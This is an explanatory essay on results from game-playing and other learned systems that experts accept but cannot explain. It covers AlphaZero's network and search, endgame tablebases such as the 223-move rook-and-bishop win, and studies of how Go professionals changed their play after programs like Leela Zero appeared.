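# Machine-discovered patterns that experts cannot articulate: game engines, protein predictors and the checking of unexplained results

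## Learned systems, and the difference between checking and explaining

Over the past decade, computer programs have produced many results that experts accept as correct but cannot explain. The best-documented examples come from chess and Go, where programs find moves that strong players would not have considered, and from protein science, where programs predict the shapes of molecules. These programs rely on patterns that no expert had stated beforehand. Specialists who study the results can sometimes describe part of a pattern, but often they can't, and they have to decide whether to rely on the result anyway.

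### Fitted numbers in place of written rules

Every chess program needs a way to judge positions, and for decades programmers wrote it by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked in Stockfish, the free program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish represented a position s as a list of features φ(s) that a chess player would look for, such as the material on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The features had weights w, and the evaluation was the weighted sum v = φ(s)ᵀw. To find out why Stockfish rated one quiet position above another, a person could look up which terms of the sum differed.

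A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data or to its own games, not from rules written by people. AlphaZero, which the same researchers built at the AI company DeepMind, has no feature list. A neural network takes its place: layer upon layer of simple arithmetic, governed by parameters that start at random values and that training then adjusts. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, put the number of parameters at 27.6 million. Nobody assigned any of them to king safety or to anything else with a name. (The handwritten approach has since lost its champion, too. By version 16, Stockfish itself evaluated positions with a specialised, fast network.)

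A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Each layer computes a new set from the activations of the layer before. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) numbers the layers from zero, which stands for the input itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) examines a network whose input consists of 7,616 numbers, 119 for each square of the board, and whose layer 19 produces 16,384, or 256 for each square. Anyone with access to the program can print all of these numbers, but they are unlabelled.

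### How the network and the search work together

AlphaZero uses a single network that takes a position s and returns a probability for every possible move (the policy, p) and a number that estimates the result (the value, v), where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. DeepMind's earlier Go programs used separate policy and value networks. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that merging them made training more efficient.

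The program runs a tree search to explore possible continuations before it chooses a move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this search for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The search starts at the current position and moves down a tree of continuations, taking the move with the highest Q + U at each branching. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already taken it.

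If the network gave one move a probability of 0.40 and the search has visited it 79 times, its bonus is proportional to 0.40/80, or 0.005. A move with a probability of 0.02 and no visits has a bonus proportional to 0.02/1, or 0.02. The unlikely move has the larger bonus, so the search will try it unless its Q is clearly worse. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once and the program updates the averages along the path. During training, AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times per move, in about 0.4 seconds, and then chose its move according to the visit counts.

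Self-play is training in which a program learns from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero began with random parameters and played both sides, using the search for every move. For each position it stored the search's move probabilities π and the eventual result z, and training adjusted the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. Because the search usually picks stronger moves than the network alone would, the network improves by imitating it, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, without using any human games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion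 Lee Sedol in 2016. The network learns only from game results and search counts, and nothing in the formula rewards a pattern for being easy to put into words.

### What an Elo gap means

Claims about the strength of such programs usually come as Elo ratings. An Elo rating places a player on a scale where the difference between two players predicts the expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. If D is the difference in points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

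E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation's handbook, calls this a close approximation to the official table. For a gap of 75 points, D/400 is 0.1875, 10^(−0.1875) is about 0.649, and E is 1/1.649, or about 0.61. The official table in FIDE (2023) gives 0.60 for gaps of 69 to 76 points. So a player 75 points stronger scores about six points in ten games.

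The worked example corrects a footnote in the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, which gives a score of 0.68 for the same gap. On FIDE's table, a score of 0.68 requires a gap of 130 to 137 points. The error doesn't affect the study's results, but it makes the gap between the two versions of AlphaZero in the study look nearly twice as wide as it was.

Ratings are also valid only within the pool of players that produced them. Ruoss and colleagues entered one of their networks on the chess site Lichess, where it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people and 2299 against other programs.

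### Protein sequences and structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which living cells use twenty standard kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence, which biologists write as a string of letters. In the cell, most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, called the structure, which largely determines which molecules the protein binds, which reactions it speeds up and where a drug might attach. Laboratories can read sequences cheaply from DNA, but measuring a structure with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years, and for some proteins every attempt has failed. Databases therefore hold hundreds of millions of sequences but only hundreds of thousands of measured structures. A program that predicts structure from sequence closes much of that gap, provided that biologists can tell when to trust its predictions.

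### Verification, explanation and opacity

Verification means establishing that a result is correct, by any kind of evidence, whether or not anyone knows why. An explanation is a statement of why a result holds that a person can follow and apply to new cases. For example, a student can apply "the knight belongs on that square because no pawn can chase it away" to other games. "The search visited this move most often" is not an explanation in this sense, because it is true of every move AlphaZero plays and doesn't help anyone find the next one.

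A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from its input to its output. It can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Someone with all 27.6 million parameters of AlphaZero's network could redo every multiplication and still learn nothing about chess. Opacity also depends on who is examining the system and with what tools, so it can decrease.

Whether a system is opaque is a separate question from whether its results can be explained. A grandmaster may be able to explain a program's move perfectly well even though the network that proposed it remains opaque. A program whose every step is plain can also produce a result for which no one can give a usable reason, as happens with exhaustive tables of chess endings.

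How much a missing explanation matters depends on what kind of check is available, and here three situations get mixed up.

In the easiest case, the expert cannot say why the result holds but can check it directly. If a traveller forgets the combination of a suitcase lock and a friend tries 471 and opens it, the number is right wherever the friend got it. Similarly, a player can check a program's forced checkmate by going through the replies and seeing that each one loses, without knowing how the program found it.

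Often the expert can check only statistically, over many cases. One dry day cannot show whether a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain was sound, but someone with a year of forecasts can count whether it rained on about seven in ten of the days given that chance. Match results between programs are also statistical evidence. In the 100 games that Silver and colleagues report between AlphaZero and Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 0.64, or a gap of about 100 Elo points. If the games are independent, ordinary sampling error puts the gap between about 70 and 135 points. The match is good evidence that AlphaZero was the stronger player under those conditions. People often infer from such results that a particular move was the best one, but the match is very weak evidence for that.

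Finally, experts cannot check some results at all. Suppose a careers adviser with thirty years' experience tells a client to take a job in one city over a job in another. The client takes it and does well. The other job might have gone better, but nobody can find out, because the client can't live both careers.

Whether a result can be checked may change over time. A biologist who cannot test a predicted protein structure today may have a measurement to compare it with next year. An agency that followed thousands of clients could learn whether its advice tends to help, though not whether it helped any particular client. Philosophers disagree about whether a result that has passed such checks but that nobody can explain counts as knowledge.

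### New concepts, or only more calculation?

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the preprint, uses two overlapping circles as a simple picture of what might be going on. H contains what humans know and the abilities that rest on it, and M contains the same for machines. ("Know" here is shorthand for what a system's activations encode and its play uses.) The overlap, M∩H, holds what both have, such as the value of a queen. H−M is human knowledge that the machine lacks. For much of AlphaGo Zero's training, it included the ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the Go board and that human beginners learn in their first lessons. M−H is what only machines know, and the standard example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol.

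Superhuman play does not by itself show that M−H contains anything interesting. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of such play: sheer computational power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. They study the last two together. The rival reading credits computational power alone. On this view, a move baffles people because its purpose lies twenty moves ahead, and a human with enough time and a perfect memory would find it by familiar means, so there would be no new concept to extract. Early chess engines fit this description well, since they evaluated positions using human knowledge and owed their strength to how many they examined.

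Search also adds much of the learned systems' playing strength. On the Elo scale that Silver and colleagues used for Go, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the formula above, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full system. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues rated AlphaZero at 2,470 with a modest search of 400 simulations, 1,992 when it used only its value estimates, and 1,777 when it used only its move probabilities.

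But calculation can't be the whole explanation. In their match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, yet Stockfish failed to win a game. The Go experiments provide a cleaner comparison, because Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on games by human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but the player built on it was weaker, and the self-play version overtook it within a day of training. The two players differed in what their networks had learned, not in how far ahead they could look. The comparison doesn't settle whether the self-play network had learned something new in kind or only how to weigh more finely what professionals already consider.

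The network that reached 2895 against people on Lichess goes further, because it uses no tree search. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the best one. Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain its strength, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Learned patterns alone are therefore enough for grandmaster-level play in fast chess. But the network learned those patterns from 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish 16, each the product of a short search. Self-play likewise trains a network to reproduce the conclusions of its own search. In both cases, the network learns to judge at a glance what previously required calculation, which is perhaps not so different from how a human master acquires intuition.

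This makes it harder to tell a concept from a calculation than the two circles suggest, and playing strength alone is not enough to distinguish them. Schut and colleagues propose a different test. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and require that it be teachable, meaning that another program or a grandmaster should do better on unfamiliar positions after studying examples of it. A long calculation that is good for only one position would fail this test.

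## Chess endgame databases: proven moves without reasons

An endgame database, or tablebase, lists the result of every chess position with a small number of pieces. Programs compute these results exhaustively from the rules of chess, without learning or estimation. Some entries are at least as hard to explain as AlphaZero's moves, even though the results are certain.

### Working backwards from checkmate

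The method is called retrograde analysis. According to Stiller (1996), the mathematician Richard Bellman worked it out for chess and checkers in the 1960s. Stiller's paper, *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, gives a history of the subject and reports Stiller's own results.

Suppose White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. The program lists every placement of the three pieces twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It then works through the list in rounds.

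1. It marks every checkmate. In one of them the Black king stands on a7, the White king on c7 and the rook on a1. The rook attacks the whole a-file, the White king covers b6, b7 and b8, and Black has no legal move.
2. It marks every position in which White, to move, can reach a checkmate. If the rook stands on h1 and the kings are where they were, White plays the rook to a1. The program records "White wins in 1".
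3. It marks every position in which Black is to move and all of Black's legal moves lead to positions marked "White wins in 1". With the Black king on a8, the White king on c7 and the rook on h1, Black's only move is to a7, and White mates. If the White king stood on d7, Black would have three moves and White could answer none of them with mate, so that position stays unmarked for now.
4. It goes back to White's moves. With the White king on d7, the rook on h1 and the Black king on a8, White can step to c7 and reach the lost position just described. The program records "White wins in 2".
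5. It repeats the last two steps, with longer and longer wins, until a complete round adds no new mark.

This takes 16 rounds for a rook against a bare king, because the longest win is 16 moves (Tamplin and Haworth 2004, *Chess Endgames*). With a queen instead of the rook, the longest win is 10 moves.

Stiller puts the procedure into a single formula. Let vᵢ be the set of positions from which White, to move, can force mate within i moves. Let W(S) be the positions from which White can move into a set S, let B(S) be the same for Black, and let ¬S be everything outside S. Leaving aside captures and stalemates, which a working program has to treat separately,

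vᵢ₊₁ = W(¬B(¬vᵢ)).

The set ¬vᵢ contains the positions where White has no win within i moves. B(¬vᵢ) contains the positions from which Black can move into ¬vᵢ, and ¬B(¬vᵢ) contains those from which Black can't. White wins within i + 1 moves by moving into ¬B(¬vᵢ). The computation ends when vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ.

### Why this is a proof, and what can still go wrong

Every position marked as a win has a complete winning strategy. In a win in 1, White has a checkmate that anyone can see on the board, and in a win in 12, White has a move after which every Black reply leads to a win in 11 or fewer.

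The unmarked positions are settled too. Once the marking has stopped, Black always has a way to stay among the unmarked positions, because otherwise the next round would have marked the position. White has no move from an unmarked position to a marked one, so Black can hold out for ever. The argument covers every case and requires no judgement, much like a computer-checked mathematical proof.

But it proves only that the method is correct, and somebody still has to write a program that follows it. The program could give wrong results if, for example, it took the shortcut of assuming that every pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes a queen. Nearly all do, but the rules also allow a rook, a bishop or a knight. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement of new tables on the chess site, gives the example of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn. To compute this ending correctly, a program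 needs the tables of 175 other eight-piece endings that promotions can lead to. If it considered only queens, it would need 8, but some of its results would be wrong. Because the program works backwards, a wrong entry can also cause errors in the entries computed from it.

Tamplin and Haworth checked the tables for up to five pieces for such errors. They gave each file a digital signature to reveal any later damage, and ran a standard verification test. They also compared tables that measure distance in different ways. For instance, the number of moves to mate can never be smaller than the number of moves to the next change of material, and they confirmed that it never was. Some of their figures differed from those of an earlier programmer, Christoph Wirth, and they traced the differences to two causes. Wirth had counted certain mirror-image positions once where their own programs counted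 them twice. He had also assumed that the winning side always makes the decisive capture, so his distances were one move too long wherever the losing side was forced to capture.

The best check is for someone else to recompute the table with a separate program. Ronald de Man, the Dutch programmer who created the Syzygy tables, did this in May 2026 for the ending of four knights against two rooks. In the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, where he posts as syzygy, he reported that his totals of wins, draws and losses matched those Marc Bourzutschky had computed with his own software. The totals covered nearly 300 billion positions with White to move. A reader pointed out that the longest win for White, the side with the knights, began from an impossible position in which two knights give check at once. De Man had also noticed this, and had left such positions in so that the two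 sets of totals could be compared. Matching totals don't prove that every entry matches, and two programmers could misread the same rule, but it is hard to think of an ordinary bug that would leave all the counts unchanged.

### A win of 223 moves

In 1991 Lewis Stiller ran a retrograde analysis of six-piece endings on a machine with 65,536 processors. A typical ending had 462 · 62 · 61 · 60 · 59 positions, or about 6.2 billion. There are 462 ways to place two kings that don't touch, not counting rotations and reflections of the board, and the other factors are the numbers of squares available for each of the remaining four pieces.

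The result for rook and bishop against two knights surprised chess players. White, with the rook and bishop, wins 96 per cent of the positions with White to move, and the hardest of them takes 223 moves against the best defence. Stiller counted moves to the safe capture of a piece, so mate takes a few more. He points out that the 96 per cent is somewhat inflated, because the side to move in a random position can often capture a piece immediately. He still classes the ending as a general win, meaning that White wins from normal starting positions.

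Most experts had thought the ending was a draw. John Roycroft, a leading authority on endgames, had listed it in 1972 as "known to be a draw". Friedrich Amelung, a chess editor in Riga, had analysed it in the 1900s and correctly considered the defence hopeless, though he could not prove it. Max Euwe, a mathematician and chess champion, examined and rejected Amelung's claim in 1940.

The longest of these wins can't be forced in an actual game, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Current tables account for this rule. *Endgame tablebases* (Silver, 2018), a history published by the chess software company ChessBase, explains that the Syzygy tables distinguish wins that hold under the rule from those it turns into draws.

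Silver also writes that experts who replayed Stiller's winning lines could find no strategy in them. The play seemed aimless for almost 200 moves, until the Black king somehow ended up at the edge of the board and the knights had trouble protecting each other.

Frederic Friedel of ChessBase told Silver about a test he had given Garry Kasparov's world championship training camp around that time. He showed the team two positions from this ending. To get from one to the other, White had to find 28 moves in a row, each the only one that kept the win. Friedel asked only which position came first, and the team could not decide. Kasparov said that the two looked equivalent and that "it is impossible to say which one is more advanced".

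This is an anecdote about one pair of positions, published more than 25 years after Stiller's result, and a coin toss would have given the right answer half the time. It is still telling because Friedel asked for so little. A player with even a rough idea of how White makes progress should see some difference between two positions 28 precise moves apart. Silver reports that Kasparov concluded he could never play the ending perfectly, but could practise against the computer until he played it slightly better than his human opponents.

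Other entries in the same tables have good explanations. In one of Stiller's examples, White has a bishop and two knights against a rook, and wins if Black is to move but only draws if White is. Black's rook is shut in a corner beside two knights that guard each other, and both kings are racing towards it from the far side of the board. If the White king gets there first, it takes the rook. If the Black king gets there first, Black gives up the rook for one knight and captures the other with the king, leaving White with a lone bishop, which cannot force mate. When Black has to move, White wins the race. When White has to move, White can only use the turn to move the bishop, and then either repeats the position or arrives too late. A reader can follow that explanation and look for the same race in another game. The program established this result and the 223-move win by the same procedure,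 so the method of proof can't explain why only one of them is intelligible.

### How far the tables reach

Tables now exist for every ending with up to seven pieces. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof credits Bojun Guo and de Man with the first free set. According to Lichess, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight, nearly a hundred times as many.

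Lichess and Bourzutschky have published part of the eight-piece set. It covers endings in which at least one White pawn and one Black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until something is captured. Only a capture can lead out of this group, so a program can solve it using only the seven-piece tables. The group contains 1.3 per cent of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in play, and its tables fill 63 tebibytes (about 69 trillion bytes). One of the positions comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts needed some thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move there, a bishop retreat into the corner, and the table confirms their finding.

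The full set would have 2,520 tables, which de Man estimates would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes. He thinks the computation is becoming feasible on a good home computer, but nobody has offered to store the results, and he does not expect the set before the end of 2030.

### Turning tables into advice

The endgame of two bishops against a knight was an early test of whether people could learn from a table. Most players considered it a draw, but in 1972 Roycroft called it "controversial or unknown" and questioned an influential analysis from 1851. In the 1980s two independent computations, one by Ken Thompson and one that Roycroft published, proved that analysis wrong. The longest win takes 66 moves. Roycroft and Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, both studied the new results. Stiller, citing a 1987 paper by Michie and Ivan Bratko, writes that people found the winning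 procedures from Thompson's tables quite difficult to understand.

At the Linares tournament of 1992, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. *A Database as a Second* recounts how Timman prepared for the resumption with publications on the computer analysis, and won. It also acknowledges that databases had had little effect on grandmaster play until then. The game shows that a strong player could learn something useful from published analysis when he knew which ending to study, though it doesn't show how much the preparation contributed to his win.

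Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, measured human mistakes in queen against rook, where the longest win takes 31 moves. With a complete table, one can count how many moves each mistake adds to the win. Jansen analysed 24 games by masters and compared the frequency and size of their mistakes with those of a player who moves at random. He then used the table to test common rules of thumb, such as giving check, by calculating how often each one helps at a given distance from the win.

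In the experiments that followed, people tried to win with the queen against programs defending with the rook. Some programs were standard database players, while others used what Jansen had learned about human play to choose moves meant to invite mistakes. People made larger errors on average against the second kind. The distance recorded in a table is therefore a poor guide to how hard a position is for a person.

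In *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), Michie set out three criteria for learning programs. A program meets the weak criterion if it uses data to do better on later data. The strong criterion also requires it to state what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion further requires that people who study those rules can apply them without the machine and perform better as a result. AlphaZero meets only the weak criterion. A tablebase doesn't learn, but a program that condensed one into a page of rules for two bishops against a knight could be judged by the ultra-strong criterion, by testing whether people who studied the page won the ending more often.

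Schut and colleagues require that a grandmaster improve after studying examples of a concept. This requirement is close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion, though it doesn't require explicit rules. Both tests assume that there is something short enough to teach. The table proves that White can force the 223-move win, but nobody knows whether any description of how to do so is much shorter than the moves themselves.

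## Go professionals and the moves they copy from programs

Go on a full-sized board has far too many positions for anyone to compute a table of certain results, so a player baffled by a program's move can only follow the rest of the game, check the move with another program, or try it out. Professionals have done all three since 2016. Because they may not consult programs during official games, and those games are recorded in full, researchers can measure how much of the programs' play humans have adopted.

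### Move 37

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. Lee lost four of them, although he and other experts had expected him to win all five, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023).

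AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Its move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the other player's stone towards the edge and concedes territory there in return for influence over the centre. The trade was familiar against a stone on the third line, but against one on the fourth line it seemed to give away too much, and students learned to avoid it. The commentators on the English-language broadcast wondered whether the move was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he answered, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

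David Silver, who led the project, later looked up what the program had computed. Its policy network, which had learned from records of human games, gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there. This figure is a forecast about human players, though people often cite it as a measure of the move's brilliance. Most moves with such a low forecast are simply bad, but AlphaGo played this one because the results of its search outweighed the forecast. The search used much the same bonus for rarely visited moves as AlphaGo Zero's, P/(1 + N). If the move with the highest probability has a probability of 0.40, a move with a probability of 0.0001 gets an equal bonus only after the search has visited the first move 3,999 times. So only a long search reaches such a move at all, and it returns repeatedly only if the positions that follow turn out well.

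Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier and then advised DeepMind, said at first that move 37 was not a human move. After some minutes he began to see how the stone worked together with the black stones already on the board. Players today usually give a similar explanation, that Black let White have the right side and the new stone combined with Black's stones along the bottom to give Black more in the centre. Students can use this explanation to look for the same trade in other games, but not to judge when the trade is worth making. AlphaGo's win also doesn't show that move 37 was the best move on the board.

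In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) quote Lee on AlphaGo's play: "It made me question human creativity."

### Learning from a program that gives no reasons

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so for about a year players had only its games to study. In February 2017 an update made the free program Leela the first public program stronger than the best human. Leela Zero, modelled on AlphaGo Zero, followed in October, and the South Korean national team trained with it. For any position, these programs list several candidate moves, the winning probability after each, and the predicted continuation.

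Before then, professionals reviewed their games in groups and argued about where they had gone wrong. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that these discussions had become "almost meaningless". A program could now show at once that a move had cut the winning probability from 60 per cent to 40.

Because open programs came out some time after AlphaGo's victory, researchers could compare the effect of seeing an AI's games with the effect of having a program to use. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The quality of the moves barely changed after players had seen AlphaGo's games, but rose markedly after the release of Leela Zero. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learn from an AI's "reasoning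 processes" rather than from its moves alone, but the program's output is a list of moves with probabilities and continuations, which contains no reasons. Players can, however, test as many alternative moves as they like and get a number for each.

South Korea's compulsory military service allowed a second comparison. Men serve for 18 to 24 months, and some professionals lost access to the programs during that time. Shin and colleagues compared them with professionals who still had access, and only those with access improved. The two groups diverged only after the open programs were released, although soldiers had missed just as much ordinary practice in 2016.

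### How to grade a move

All these studies need a number for the quality of a move, and they get it from a program. Let V(s, a) be the winning probability that the program computes after move a in position s. If the program prefers move p and the player chose h, the player's loss is

Δ = V(s, p) − V(s, h).

If the program gives its own move a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 51 per cent, the loss is 3 percentage points. If the player chose the same move as the program, the loss is zero. In the 2021 study, the average loss was 3.52 percentage points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounted for much of the total.

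Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to the first thirty moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, using Leela Zero to grade the moves. Players lost an average of 2.47 points per move before Leela was released in February 2017 and 0.756 points less afterwards, an improvement of about 30 per cent. The gain was only about 0.22 points in the first full quarter and then grew by about 0.12 every quarter. This slow start fits the small change that Shin and colleagues found before October 2017. No improvement followed the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the professionals, so extra practice against a machine can't explain the gain.

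Players showed signs of copying. The younger half, who were under 27 when Leela came out, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older half. Their agreement with the program's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than the older half's, but their agreement with its top five choices rose by only 1.8 percentage points more. Part of the change therefore came from players replacing a move the program already rated highly with the one it rated highest.

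The method is partly circular because Leela Zero graded the players, many of whom had trained with it. Suppose the program rates one of two equally good openings a point higher. A player who copies that choice will gain a point on the researchers' scale without playing any better.

The same problem affects comparisons with the past. When Shin and colleagues used another program, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, they found little improvement in the 66 years before 2016 and a steep rise afterwards. Some of the flat stretch may reflect changes in style that KataGo doesn't score as improvements. Using KataGo instead of Leela Zero doesn't remove the circularity, because both programs build on AlphaGo Zero's method and professionals train with both.

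Still, the programs' evaluations should be better than a professional's on average. On the Elo scale that Choi and colleagues use, the best humans are rated around 3,800 and recent programs well above 4,000. But the programs can be badly wrong in particular positions, and a trained amateur can beat KataGo by exploiting a blind spot.

Game results provide a check that doesn't depend on any program. They can show whether one group has gained on another, but not whether professionals as a whole have improved, since every decisive game between two people has one winner and one loser however well they both play. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. In a regression that controls for other differences, the gain shrinks to 2.4 percentage points. Choi and colleagues attribute only 18.9 per cent of that to better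 opening moves, so openings learned from programs probably do win some games, but not many. The rest of the gain could come from better play later in the game, or from the ordinary rise of a strong generation.

### New games built from the same corners

Go players usually begin in the corners, where territory is easiest to secure. Over centuries they have worked out standard sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. The programs overturned many of these. A well-known example is the early invasion at the 3-3 point, the intersection three lines from both edges. Teachers used to warn against it because it gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. Professionals adopted it after programs started playing it.

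In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how far this went. From 69,996 professional games played between 2003 and 2021, they extracted the first eight alternating moves in the corner where the players first clashed. The sequence that became the most common after February 2017 had almost never occurred before then, but it soon made up 18.7 per cent of the total. For fifteen years, the four most common sequences of each year had together made up 8 to 13 per cent. Their share then rose to as much as 37 per cent.

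Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares, H = Σ qᵢ², where qᵢ is the share of sequence i. If n sequences are equally common, H is 1/n. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so the variety in professional openings fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common sequences to about 20.

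The strongest players converged most. The ten most common sequences of 2021 made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of players, against 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players are better able to understand why the new sequences work. But playing a sequence often is weak evidence of understanding it, and top players also have the most to gain from preparing their openings thoroughly.

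This loss of variety seems to conflict with the 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that play had become more original. For each game, they found the first move that made the whole sequence new to their database and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game whose sequence became new at move 10 scored 50. Scores jumped after 2016, meaning games became unique earlier.

Both findings can be true, because a game can be new as a whole and still consist almost entirely of familiar parts. A board has four corners, so ten common corner sequences allow 10,000 combinations, even before anyone varies the order of the moves.

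The data in the 2023 study don't show that novelty made the players better, although its title also suggests this. Before the programs, new moves graded about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap shrank to about 0.09 points, but new moves were still worse. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the novelty caused the improvement.

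### Do players understand what they copy?

Some readers took the rising curve as evidence of a revival in human play. The essayist Karlsson wrote that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. He later corrected himself, because he had mistaken the lines marking the uncertainty around the average for the range from the weakest player to the strongest.

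A competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* and argues that professionals have memorised the openings that programs play most and learned very little else. Most of the first sixty moves come from joseki that players know by heart. In a typical tournament game, the writer makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and they matter less than later ones. If players understood the moves they copy, they should also play better after the copied moves end, but the writer sees no sign that they do.

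Shin and colleagues had tested for memorisation. In one test they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. The critic replies that an early position often has more than ten moves of nearly equal value and that players know several of them, so many memorised moves remain in the data.

In other tests they looked at moves 21 to 50, and at replies to an opponent's move that differed from the program's choice. Quality had risen in these too. By move 21, 99 per cent of games are unique, so nobody could have memorised the right move for the whole board. But players memorise moves for individual corners. By move 7, one of the critic's own practice games matched none of the 80,000 others it was compared with, yet at move 36 both players were still choosing moves they knew from the local position.

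I think the critic wins this exchange.

Players have converged on a few corner sequences, as one would expect if they were memorizing local patterns. But choosing the pattern that suits the other three corners still takes judgement, and none of the tests can show whether that judgement has improved.

The results by phase of the game are more informative:

| Study | Moves examined | Change after the programs appeared |
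|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2021 | Whole games | Gains in each player's first 50 moves, none in moves 51 to 140 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | First 30 moves, extended in steps to 180 | Younger players' extra gain per move falls from 0.203 points over 30 moves to 0.050 over 180 |
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | First 60 moves | Gains up to move 50 |

The critic's case rests on the 2021 study, which counts each player's moves separately, so a player's fiftieth move is about move 100 of the game. The gains therefore continued well past move 60, through almost half of an average Korean professional game of 216 moves. By then, on the critic's own account, players no longer rely mainly on memorised sequences. The confusion probably comes from the 2023 study, which counts both players' moves together but cites the earlier result as if it concerned moves 1 to 60. The two studies also leave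 unclear what happened between moves 50 and 100, since the later one reports no gain for the last ten moves it examined.

In the figures from Choi and colleagues, younger players gained 0.203 points per move more than older players over the first 30 moves of a game. Each player makes 15 of those moves, so the extra gain adds up to roughly 3.0 points. Over 180 moves, it averages 0.050 points per move, or 4.5 points across each player's 90 moves. The 75 later moves therefore contributed roughly 1.5 points, or 0.02 each, which is close to zero and about a tenth of the gain per move in the opening. This comparison leaves out any improvement that younger and older players shared.

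So the gains do end, though not where the critic says. Choi and colleagues found that players have even shifted some of their thinking time from the corner sequences to the later stages, but the 2021 data show no benefit there.

One possible reason is that the measure is less sensitive late in the game. White receives a few bonus points for moving second, and when tuesdaybornwhale raised the bonus from 6.5 to 7.5 on an empty board, a program's estimate of White's chances rose from 44 to 60 per cent. Losing a single point of territory early on can therefore look like a serious mistake, while a player whose chances are already down to 10 per cent can lose at most another 10 percentage points. The critic raises this to show that the measure exaggerates early mistakes, but it also means that better play in lopsided late positions would hardly register. This can't be the whole explanation, because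 the average loss was largest in each player's moves 31 to 60, and moves 51 to 60 didn't improve either.

Shin and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that positions in the middle of the game are complex and seldom resemble one another, so a lesson from one game is hard to use in the next. Opening positions recur, which makes them the easiest to learn, with or without understanding. A lack of progress in the middle game therefore doesn't prove that players learned their openings by rote. Settling the question would take a test on unfamiliar positions before and after study, like the one Schut and colleagues gave to chess grandmasters.

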